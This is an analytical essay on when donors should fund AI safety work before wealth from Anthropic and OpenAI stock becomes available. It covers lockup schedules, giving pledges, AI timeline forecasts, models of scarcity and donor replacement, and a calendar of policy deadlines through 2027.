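# Time-sensitive AI safety funding before AI-company wealth arrives

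## What money is coming to AI safety, and when can it be spent?

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. AI companies do some of this work, and charitable donors pay for much of the rest, including independent groups that test AI models, research on making AI systems do what people intend, training programmes and policy institutes. Until now, a small number of wealthy people have supplied most of the donated money. This is changing because AI companies have made many of their founders and staff very rich, and many of these people have said they will give large sums away.

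The biggest pool of money coming to AI safety is stock in Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Most insiders cannot yet sell or donate the bulk of their shares. Until they can, the field depends on *early donors*, the people and institutions able to give now. Some of what early donors could fund would do about as much good if it were funded in 2028. Other gifts are *time-sensitive opportunities*, which achieve much less if the same sum comes later. To tell the two apart, donors need to estimate when the *new wealth* will become available, meaning money for philanthropy that comes from stock in AI companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. They also need to estimate when the decisive period for AI will be, because a gift that produces results only after that period does little good.

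### When Anthropic's shares come free

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that stock options and similar promises could still create, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The price has fluctuated since trading opened at $111.50. The shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November and $111.78 a week later, according to *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026), a Korean guide to the listing.

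The swings happen partly because only between 8% and 9% of the company's shares trade. Nearly all the rest are under a *lockup*, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell, and often may not donate, their stock. Anthropic's lockup ends in stages. The share counts below come from the prospectus, as reported in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The two final deadlines follow from Canelakes's report, and the dollar values are the share counts multiplied by $83.

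| Date | What comes free | Shares, at most | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2026 | First sales by staff, ex-staff and non-founder executives | 315 million | $26 billion |
| 15 Dec 2026 | Restricted shares | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 5 Jan 2027 | Restricted shares | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 19 Jan 2027 | Restricted shares | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 Feb 2027 | Restricted shares | 353 million | $29 billion |
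| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Restricted shares | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |
| Mid-May 2027 at the latest | End of the general lockup (180 days) | Most holders' remaining shares | |
| 18 Nov 2027 at the latest | End of the founders' lockup (365 days) | The founders' remaining shares | |

Charities probably won't receive a flood of money by February. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists the December-to-February releases as "other" restricted shares, separate from the first-day allowance for staff, which was capped at 10% of the group's holdings. If that cap equals roughly 316 million shares, the group holds about 3.2 billion, worth over $260 billion at the offer price, and about nine tenths of them stayed locked after the first day. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*,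 Pollard (2026) likewise reported for the Associated Press that many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until next spring.

The general lockup ends by mid-May at the latest, but it could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Some staff also had cash before the listing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an offer in February 2026 that let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Those who sold could already donate. So a small part of the new wealth started arriving some months ago, and much more will probably arrive around the middle of 2027.

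### Three promises of very different firmness

Headlines tend to add Anthropic's charitable commitments together. They are three separate things, and they run on different clocks.

The company's own commitment is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned company announced in October. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the total, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch, as cited by Canelakes, put that baseline at the $83 offer price, so the next addition would come at around $124.50 a share. The fund has no timetable for paying money out, though Anthropic has promised more detail on governance in the coming months. Its purposes are broad, and none of the money has to go to AI safety. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*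 (Sataua, 2026) reports that the fund could support nonprofits or send money directly to particular groups of people, including workers affected by AI.

Staff pledges are closer to being available to spend. About half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares through a programme in which the company matches them, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. At a price of $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. The Public Benefit Fund brings the total to $156 billion. All of this is stock, so the total depends on the share price. Canelakes repeated the calculation at $83 and got $136 billion. The 2 December closing price gives about $184 billion, an increase of nearly $50 billion within a week that could reverse as quickly.

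That total excludes the best-known pledge, by Anthropic's seven cofounders, to give away 80% of their personal stakes, about $112 billion at the offer price. In the filing for the listing, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the amounts, dates and recipients remain open. The founders also face the longest lockup, which lasts 365 days or until shortly after third-quarter 2027 results, whichever comes first, though some of their stock may be released after about 180 days. The legal wording is weak evidence of bad faith, since hardly any giving pledges are binding. But early donors can't count on the founders to fund a particular cause by a particular date.

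### Why a donated share may still be years from a charity

Suppose an employee does everything as fast as the rules permit and donates shares in May 2027. Many will use a *donor-advised fund* (DAF), a kind of US charitable account, and Anthropic has partnered with providers of them such as Daffy. The employee transfers shares to the provider, which is itself legally a charity. The gift is then complete for tax purposes, and the employee gets the deduction at once. The money can sit there, invested, until the employee recommends a grant to a working charity. For that second step there is no deadline. Canelakes points out that DAFs have no annual payout requirement, so shares in them may take longer still to reach anyone who does the work. (The usual recipients are 501(c)(3) organisations, the US nonprofit type whose donors get a deduction, and not the 501(c)(4) groups that may lobby without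 limit.)

Even in the optimistic case, the money looks likely to sit for some months after May 2027. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, told Pollard he expects this generation to give faster, because people who work in AI can already see its effects. Nash has a stake in this because he sells the accounts, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy who doesn't, also expects more urgency from donors who think AI brings extreme peril. The record of earlier tech fortunes suggests slower giving. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they are busy. The founders of Facebook were an exception and set up their philanthropies around the time the company listed. Anthropic's staff are plausibly closer to that exception, but somebody still has to choose recipients, check them and agree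 on budgets. Doing that for $20 million will take time for a person with a demanding job at a fast-growing company.

### OpenAI's foundation and its listing

The second large pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and another $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million, spread over more than 200 organisations, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. OpenAI has not yet listed. It filed confidentially in June without settling on a date, according to Wehner (2026), *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In August its finance chief told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if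 growth held up, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Growth has since stalled, with EconoTimes putting annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. With three weeks of the year left, 2027 is the reasonable assumption. If OpenAI's staff then face a lockup like Anthropic's, much of their money will not be available before late 2027 or 2028.

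### The other calendar: when AI may outrun the money

AI safety funding is urgent because some forecasts put the decisive period for AI fairly soon. If powerful AI were thirty years away, waiting one year for a far larger sum would matter little. One group has recently revised its forecasts substantially.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, tracks two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* beats the best human experts at virtually every task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving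 before 2028 at 35–65%.

Their main evidence is an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance below 4% of that much acceleration by November. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. The runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure give a median of February 2027, and also conditioning on the slower pace in May makes the date later. A simpler extrapolation of recent progress gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much faster AI company staff say they work with AI gives the latest date, mid-2028.

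The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it would normally be, because they overlap a good deal. More than one depends on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. A figure near the bottom of that range would push some of these dates back. Other methods depend on what Anthropic reports about its own automation. The authors say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

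The group's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed, and then the forecast jumped in November. Each revision this year has been towards earlier dates, which deserves some weight, but a forecast that moves this far in one quarter can move back in another.

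Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), takes a more cautious view. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, the head of its work on those subjects writes that transformative AI may arrive "within the next few years", but that this is uncertain and most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if it takes much longer. A few years could mean 2027 or 2030, and a donor's decisions would be rather different in each case.

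The difference becomes clear after accounting for *lead time*, the time between paying for something and its first useful output. Suppose a research group needs twelve months to hire people and produce results. If it receives money in January 2027, it produces results in January 2028. A six-month delay in funding pushes those results to July 2028, when, even under the slowest of the November methods, AI would do the research better than the group could. The *loss from delay*, the share of a gift's value that disappears between now and a stated later date, might then be nearly total. If transformative AI comes in 2032, the same delay shortens the group's useful life by perhaps a tenth. These numbers are only an illustration, and they depend on human work no longer mattering once AI can do research, which nobody knows.

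The value of this money is also linked to the pace of AI progress. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft reported that Claude estimated 10%, and would have guessed higher. Such a crash would wipe out most of the new wealth. But it would probably also mean that AI was advancing more slowly than investors had thought, and another commenter suggested that funding might be worth much less in that world. The problem for a donor who waits is the opposite case, in which the stock soars because AI is advancing fast and the money becomes available too late to be of much use.

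### Who gives now, and how much

Most early AI safety funding now passes through Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track for over $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI safety now makes up about half of its giving across all causes, which *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts at $2 billion for the year.

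Grantees will likely spend much less this year than the headline figure, because some of the 2026 grants cover several years. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Other early donors give smaller amounts. They include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, advisers such as Longview Philanthropy who place money for wealthy clients, and the Astralis Foundation. This autumn Astralis ran a call for about $10 million of work on the role countries other than the US and China can play, as described in its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. A rough estimate for all AI safety philanthropy is somewhat over $1 billion a year in new commitments, most of it from one institution. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so today's money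 may be less independent of the new wealth than it looks.

By comparison, the money on the way is enormous. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that new donors would give around $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of their assets annually. That estimate covers both Anthropic and OpenAI, and includes giving to every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. Nobody knows what share will go to AI safety, or how far donors whose wealth comes from AI companies will favour work that suits those companies. If AI safety received a twentieth, that would be $2 billion a year, about double the present rate of commitments.

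A sum like that raises the *replacement probability*, the chance that a later donor would fund the same thing if an early donor did not. It also lowers the value of the later *marginal dollar*, the next dollar a donor or a field would spend once its better uses have funding. Both effects favour giving now to things that cannot wait, and both depend on the new money arriving in time. The staff's shares should be free by mid-May 2027, and the first large grants from them could follow that summer if donors are quick. The founders' shares may stay locked until November 2027, and money that goes through DAFs, the Public Benefit Fund or OpenAI could easily take until 2028. The wait for this money therefore runs from December 2026 to a date between mid-2027 and 2028, and the November forecasts have superhuman AI researchers arriving in the same period.

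## What makes a donation time-sensitive?

A donor with money in December 2026 has two reasons to give it before the new wealth arrives. First, AI safety groups have less money now than they will probably have in 2028, so an extra dollar does more good now, almost whatever it pays for. Second, some opportunities expire, and a donor who waits will get a much worse version or nothing.

People tend to call both scarcity and expiry "urgent", but scarcity is a reason to give more in total this year, while expiry is a reason to pick particular gifts. Expiry would still matter even if no new money were coming.

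### Scarcity and the ninefold hurdle

*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025) illustrates the scarcity argument with an example. Jeff Kaufman was deciding whether to give more than his usual 50% by drawing on his savings. He imagined having $200,000 to give to his preferred charity, which would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The $100,000 that he could give in either year adds 9% to this year's budget or 1% to next year's.

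How much better it is to give everything now depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as a budget grows. A common default is logarithmic value, where every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. Under that assumption, giving another $100,000 now raises this year's budget from $1.1 million to $1.2 million and adds ln(1.2/1.1), about 0.087. Holding it until next year raises that year's budget from $10 million to $10.1 million and adds ln(10.1/10), about 0.010. To do as much good next year, the held-back money would have to raise the budget by the same proportion as this year, to $10.91 million, which means the $100,000 would have to grow about ninefold in one year, to $909,000.

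Some theory supports using a logarithm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a field with many separate problems, some far harder than others, where the hard ones are no more valuable to solve than the easy ones. If people solve the easy problems first, each doubling of effort brings about as much benefit as the last. He warned that this pattern may not hold near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety is arguably still near its beginning.

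Funders sometimes assume that the value of an extra dollar declines more gently. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Coefficient Giving assumed logarithmic returns by default in its grantmaking, but in 2021 chose a flatter curve for GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. On the flatter curve, a tenfold increase in the budget cuts the value of an extra dollar to 42% of what it was, compared with 10% under logarithmic returns.

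The ninefold figure is quite sensitive to this choice, and even more so to how much money later donors bring. The table below recalculates Kaufman's example under other assumptions. Each entry is the factor by which the held-back $100,000 must grow in a year to match giving it now.

| What others give the charity next year | Logarithmic returns | Flatter returns |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million for certain | 9.1 | 2.3 |
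| $3 million for certain | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Even chance of $10 million or $1 million | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The $3 million row is closer to what might happen to AI safety funding as a whole. An extra $2 billion a year, a twentieth of Berger's estimate for all causes, would roughly triple the field's funding. Giving now would still be better, since few donors can count on a 40% return in a year, but the advantage is much smaller than in the original example.

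The last row concerns Kaufman's assumption that later donors will like the same charity. If the chance of that is only 50%, the hurdle falls from nine to 1.7, because most of the value of holding money back comes from the case where the new donors never turn up. Kaufman listed this among his own doubts, and also worried that Anthropic might fail or take a long time to list. When he wrote, a prediction market expected a listing around June 2027, and people were talking of a $300 billion valuation. Anthropic listed seven months earlier than the market expected, at about five times that valuation. His case for expecting a lot of money therefore looks stronger now, but little more is known about which charities the money will go to.

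His example also treats the two years as separable, meaning that the total good is this year's plus next year's and neither budget affects the other. This can fail for ordinary reasons. If the charity can't hire anyone before the year ends and carries the extra $100,000 over, it spends $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year, which is the plan Kaufman rejected. Next year's donors may also see a healthy bank balance and give less. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from 2014, accepted that the following year's donors might partly cancel out that year's gifts this way. A charity that is confident of getting the $10 million might also spend some of its reserves now, leaving it less short of money this year than its donations suggest.

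Large funders can also reduce the scarcity by spending sooner. Coefficient Giving says it is making grants faster partly because a wave of new donors is likely, and organisations need time to hire and plan. Its grantmaking is now limited mainly by staff time, so the groups it has recently funded may have plenty of money while others, whose applications nobody has had time to read, are still short. An early donor relying on scarcity should probably look for groups whose applications are still unread.

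### Expiry and replacement

When an opportunity to give may expire, the calculation has to include what a later donor could still buy. V₀ is the good a gift does if made now, and V₁ is the good the same sum does for the same purpose at a stated later date. The loss from delay is the fall from V₀ to V₁, as a share of V₀. If V₀ is 1 and V₁ is 0.1, the loss from delay is 90%.

An early donor also needs to know whether anyone else would fund the work. If the early donor holds back, a later donor funds it with probability q, the replacement probability, and the work then produces V₁. Otherwise nobody funds it. If the early donor gives, the work produces V₀, and a later donor who would have funded it can spend that money on something else. The value of that other spending is m, the value of the later donor's marginal dollar scaled to the size of the gift.

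Funding now is therefore worth V₀ + qm, and holding back is worth qV₁. The difference is

**gain from funding now = V₀ − q(V₁ − m).**

The bracketed term is the value given up when an early gift sends a later donor elsewhere. If q is zero, nobody else would have paid, so the gain is all of V₀, however slowly the opportunity fades. If q is 1 and the later donor's next-best option is worthless, the gain is V₀ − V₁, the value that waiting would have destroyed. The loss from delay therefore matters more when somebody else is more likely to pay later.

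Three cases with illustrative numbers, all using V₀ = 1 and m = 0.1, show how far apart the answers can be.

| Gift | V₁ | q | Gain from funding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring gift | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary work that later donors like | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary work that later donors avoid | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

For the expiring gift, V₁ equals m, meaning that a later donor would do no better by funding it late than by making any other marginal grant. The bracket is therefore zero, and q makes no difference. For ordinary work that later donors like, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.235, because most of what the early donor buys would have happened anyway, a little later.

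Funding the work that later donors avoid does nearly as much good now as funding the expiring gift, even though that work loses only 5% of its value by waiting and so doesn't seem urgent. It might be a campaign for strict legal limits on AI companies, if donors whose fortunes come from those companies prefer not to pay for one. An early donor who asks only whether the opportunity will still exist in 2028 would pass it over, and it might then go unfunded in 2028 as well.

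The formula also works for gifts of different quality. If later donors like an ordinary project, it has to do more than six times as much good per dollar as the expiring gift for funding it now to gain as much. If they avoid the project, it has to do only about 9% more good per dollar.

The results depend heavily on m, and 0.1 is a pessimistic choice. Logarithmic returns imply that value if the field's funding grows tenfold, as in Kaufman's example. If funding triples, m is about a third, and the gain on ordinary work that later donors like rises from 0.24 to about 0.45. With the flatter curve, that gain reaches 0.74. So the case for leaving popular work to the newcomers is strong only if extra money will do very little good once they arrive. If it will still do a lot of good, displacing a later donor loses little value, because the displaced money goes to something nearly as useful.

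The formula and Kaufman's example seem to conflict over popular charities. Kaufman would give early to a charity that later donors will fund generously, but such a gift scores lowest of the three under the formula. The two rest on different assumptions about what the money buys. If a group monitors AI incidents, a donor in 2028 can't fund monitoring that didn't happen in 2027, so q is effectively zero for that year's work. If the group instead wants to build a test for dangerous capabilities that would be about as useful in 2028, a later donor can pay for the same test. Kaufman treats a charity's years as separable, which fits the monitoring but not the test. Many charities do both kinds of work, so a donor may have to ask which kind an extra $100,000 would pay for.

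### How well can anyone estimate replacement?

Global health donors have been estimating their effect on other funders for longer. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes how GiveWell began to put explicit numbers on both the chance of displacing other funders and the value of what those funders would do instead. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (June 2024) gives an example from a programme that provides children with preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not, and a 65% chance in Togo. It judged that money displaced from the Global Fund, one of those two funders, would do about 14% as much good elsewhere.

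With those numbers and no loss from delay, the formula gives a gain of 0.83 in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo. GiveWell's full estimates were about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so replacement seems to explain a good part of the gap between the two, but not all of it.

Scarcity also affects m, because the value of displaced money depends on how rich the displaced funder is. In a reply to a reader, a GiveWell staff member explained that GiveWell values a dollar displaced from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, at roughly half of one displaced from the Global Fund, because Gavi has been so successful at raising money.

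Another reader asked why GiveWell had chosen 20% and 65%, and whether any evidence supported them. The staff member conceded that they were subjective guesses, though GiveWell has occasionally checked how often programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) calls the question a major uncertainty in the analysis of its top charities, and recommends a grant to study it. GiveWell was guessing about established institutions with long records of grants. Most of the AI safety donors who will matter in 2028 have made few large grants or none, so any value of q for them is even less certain. A donor would do better to try both 0.3 and 0.8 for q and see whether the decision changes.

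A single q leaves out some complications. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), written for the donor network Founders Pledge, starts from a model in which all funders agree on what is best and share a single budget, then lists where that model goes wrong. In practice, funders disagree, some hear of opportunities that others don't, and a project needs to appeal to only one of them. An unusual project may therefore have a better chance of funding from hundreds of newly rich Anthropic staff, each with their own views, than from one large foundation. An early gift can also attract later money, for instance when seed funding lets a small group grow enough to absorb a big grant. The formula has no term for this effect, so it would understate the value of such a gift.

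Donors also affect q by trying to guess it. In GiveWell's "giver's dilemma", two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, so each has a reason to keep quiet and let the other pay. Early donors who leave popular work to Anthropic's staff are in Alice's position, and that work could go unfunded if the staff don't give. In 2015, GiveWell was advising Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and recommended that it fill the most valuable gaps completely, whatever other donors did (*Good Ventures and giving now vs. later*, 2015).

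### What kinds of work lose value by waiting?

The formula takes V₁ as given, so to guess it for a whole category of work, a donor needs some idea of why timing matters. In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations for work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He was writing about labour, but his reasoning also applies to the money that pays for it.

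One reason to wait is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord calls this *nearsightedness* in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. People who work on the problem later know more and have better tools. Somebody who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

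Against this he sets three reasons to act early:

- *Course-setting* is work that changes the direction of the whole effort. If a field is training the wrong kind of specialist, finding that out in the first year saves more than finding it out in the fifth.
- *Self-improvement* means lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. The sooner somebody makes the gain, the longer they can use it.
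- *Growth* is work that increases the amount of work others do later. Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred hours later on, though he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

He added *serial depth*, with less confidence. Some research has to proceed in stages, so ten teams working for one year can't replace one team working for ten. He wasn't sure how many years ahead such work needs to start.

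Ord thought these effects could be very large. Specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He advised building the field first and leaving most of the direct research for later decades.

But he was writing when surveyed experts put even odds on human-level AI by about 2040, some 25 years away. In December 2026, donors are mostly choosing between giving now and giving nine to eighteen months later, so growth has much less time to compound. If early money goes into something that grows by 20% a year, a nine-month delay leaves it about 13% smaller at any given later date. If it doubles every year, the delay leaves it about 40% smaller. Those losses are real but far smaller than a factor of ten. Nearsightedness should also shrink because the threat is closer, though donors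 can still learn a fair amount by waiting, since forecasts in this field can jump within three months.

The 2014 argument also didn't account for uncertainty about when the danger will come, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If it comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra piece of direct work counts for more, whereas if it comes late, a much larger field will have had decades to prepare. He used rough estimates from colleagues to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Their median estimate was that early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely, but they judged current work 1.5 times as relevant to the early case and expected the late case to receive ten times the resources. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable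 as work aimed at late arrival.

A second version of his model, in which today's work draws in more work tomorrow, reversed the result and made work on late arrival 50% more valuable than work on early arrival. He had only five to eight guesses for each number, and replacing one person's guess with another's could change the answer. The structure of the argument still holds, and Ord accepted it, writing in a postscript that direct work as a hedge against early danger "can be a large effect".

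More recently, Ord has warned against hedging too far in that direction. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, his median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 20%, so a book or a new research field that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its expected value. He wrote this before the AI Futures Project's November revision, and someone who accepts the newer forecasts would discount such projects much more. Ord also makes the scarcity argument that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today.

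Future AI, like future donors, could replace today's work. *Which questions can't we punt?*, also from Forethought, argues that strategy researchers should postpone questions that much more capable AI will be able to study later, and concentrate on decisions people must make before then. A commenter calculated that if there is a 50% chance that AI will later do over a hundred times as much work on a question, human work on it today loses about half its value. At 90%, it loses about nine tenths. The formula gives the same results if V₁ = 1, m = 0 and q is the chance that AI takes over the work. The commenter doubted that q could exceed 90% for many topics, since outsiders may lack access to the best systems or need the answer sooner than expected.

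Another commenter noted that the argument applies only to pure thinking. Monitoring for new diseases and building a political coalition involve delays that more thought can't remove, so if a donor postpones funding them, no amount of AI labour may make up the lost time.

### Testing for false urgency

Anyone raising money has a reason to call a gift urgent, and fundraisers set many of their own deadlines. Donors can identify most of the weak claims by asking a few questions.

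1. **Who set the date, and what changes the day after?** A year-end appeal usually follows the donor's tax year. That deadline is real for the donor, who can meet it by paying into a donor-advised fund, but the charity can normally do as much with the money in January. A parliamentary vote is different, because the group asking for money can't move it.

2. **Where does the matching money go if the drive falls short?** If the matching donor would give it to the charity anyway, nothing expires. GiveWell (2011) suspected that the higher the claimed "leverage" on a gift, the likelier it is that somebody else is using that gift as leverage on their own.

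3. **When does the window open again?** Suppose lawmakers will reconsider a rule in two years, with the same odds of success, and the rule would do good for ten years. Missing this round costs about a fifth of the benefit. If the decisive period for AI ends in 2028, missing it costs nearly everything. A donor's view of AI timelines can settle whether a window that reopens is urgent at all.

4. **Can the work still make the deadline?** Work with a lead time of a year won't influence a decision due in June. The deadline is genuine, but the gift is already late, and V₀ is low along with V₁.

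5. **Would a promise do?** Some groups can hire in January on a written commitment of money for June. They need somebody to carry the risk, and may not need cash for months.

6. **Who else has seen it?** Money that moves quickly already exists. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a multi-donor fund, founded in 2023, that specialises in time-sensitive gaps, and the platform Manifund, which can turn grants around in days. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. If several fast funders have looked at an urgent proposal and passed, a donor should find out why before assuming that they were merely slow.

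## Which policy decisions may be made before the new money can act?

Many legislative deadlines fall between December 2026 and the end of 2027, before much of the new wealth can reach anyone. A deadline alone doesn't make a gift urgent, because Congress may never hold the vote or may undo the result a year later.

### How a policy window works

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three processes that run largely independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals, often for years and with little attention, and the politics shift because of an election or a change in the public mood. A policy window opens when the three briefly coincide, so that lawmakers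 want to solve a problem, have a proposal ready and can find the votes. It closes when news coverage turns to other topics, when officials feel they have done enough, or when nobody has a workable text ready.

Some policy windows open on a schedule, as with a new Congress or an annual budget, and others follow an accident or a scandal. Kingdon was mainly explaining how subjects get onto the agenda, and windows are much easier to spot afterwards, so a fundraiser's claim that one is open is a forecast.

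Donors mostly pay for people to be ready for policy decisions. Lawyers draft bills and comment on others' drafts, researchers prepare evidence and testify at hearings, and lobbyists find out which clauses lawmakers' staff would still change. Someone also has to persuade groups with different aims to back the same text.

A House bill from this summer suggests how quickly outside groups have to work to influence legislation. On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden many state AI laws. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, opposed it. According to a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors then revised the part on advanced AI during seven weeks of outside comments. They narrowed the override, tightened the rules on audits and reporting, and introduced the result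 on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which Public Knowledge endorsed. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department.

The comments may not have caused the changes, since the sponsors may already have planned to make concessions. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that they had called their draft "the start of a serious national conversation". But seven weeks is less time than many organisations need to hire one person. A group that already employed a lawyer in June could respond to the draft before the sponsors revised it, but a group whose grant arrived in August could not.

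### The calendar to the end of 2027

| When | What is decided | If donors miss it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The annual defence bill, with possible limits on AI chip exports | The bill returns in 2027, but chips sold meanwhile stay sold |
| 3 January 2027 | The present Congress ends and its unpassed bills lapse | Sponsors can reintroduce them at once |
| January to spring 2027 | New Senate leaders choose their first AI bills and decide whether to set up an AI committee | This Congress sits until January 2029, so later bills are possible |
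| 12 January to 31 May 2027 | Texas session, with most bills due by 12 March | The next regular session is in January 2029 |
| January to early June 2027 | New York session | The legislature returns in January 2028 |
| January to mid-September 2027 | California session, with new bills due around late February | Unfinished bills can carry over into 2028 |
| Summer to December 2027 | The next defence bill | The bill returns in 2028 |
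| 2 August 2027 | In the EU, general-purpose AI models released before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act | Changing this takes new EU legislation |
| 2 December 2027 | Most EU rules on high-risk uses of AI begin | The EU could postpone them again |

A new gift can do little to change the December defence bill, because its negotiators will finish before a new grantee could hire anybody. The European dates matter less than they seem to, because EU legislators made the main choices in 2024. The duties on general-purpose models, the part closest to AI safety, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. Work on enforcement and technical standards will continue for years, so a donor in 2028 could still pay for much of it.

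The effect of delay on state legislation varies by state. An employee whose Anthropic shares unlock in mid-May 2027 could give to a Texas campaign about two weeks before the session ends, but two months after the deadline for filing bills. Texas has no regular session after that until 2029, so for a donor who expects the decisive period to end in 2028, the delay would remove nearly all of the gift's value. In California, home to most of the leading AI companies, lawmakers amend bills and hold their final votes in the summer, so money that arrives in June can still help an organisation already working there.

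### The Congress that sits from January

Democrats won both chambers in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, but the result still gives the new majority a reason to act on AI.

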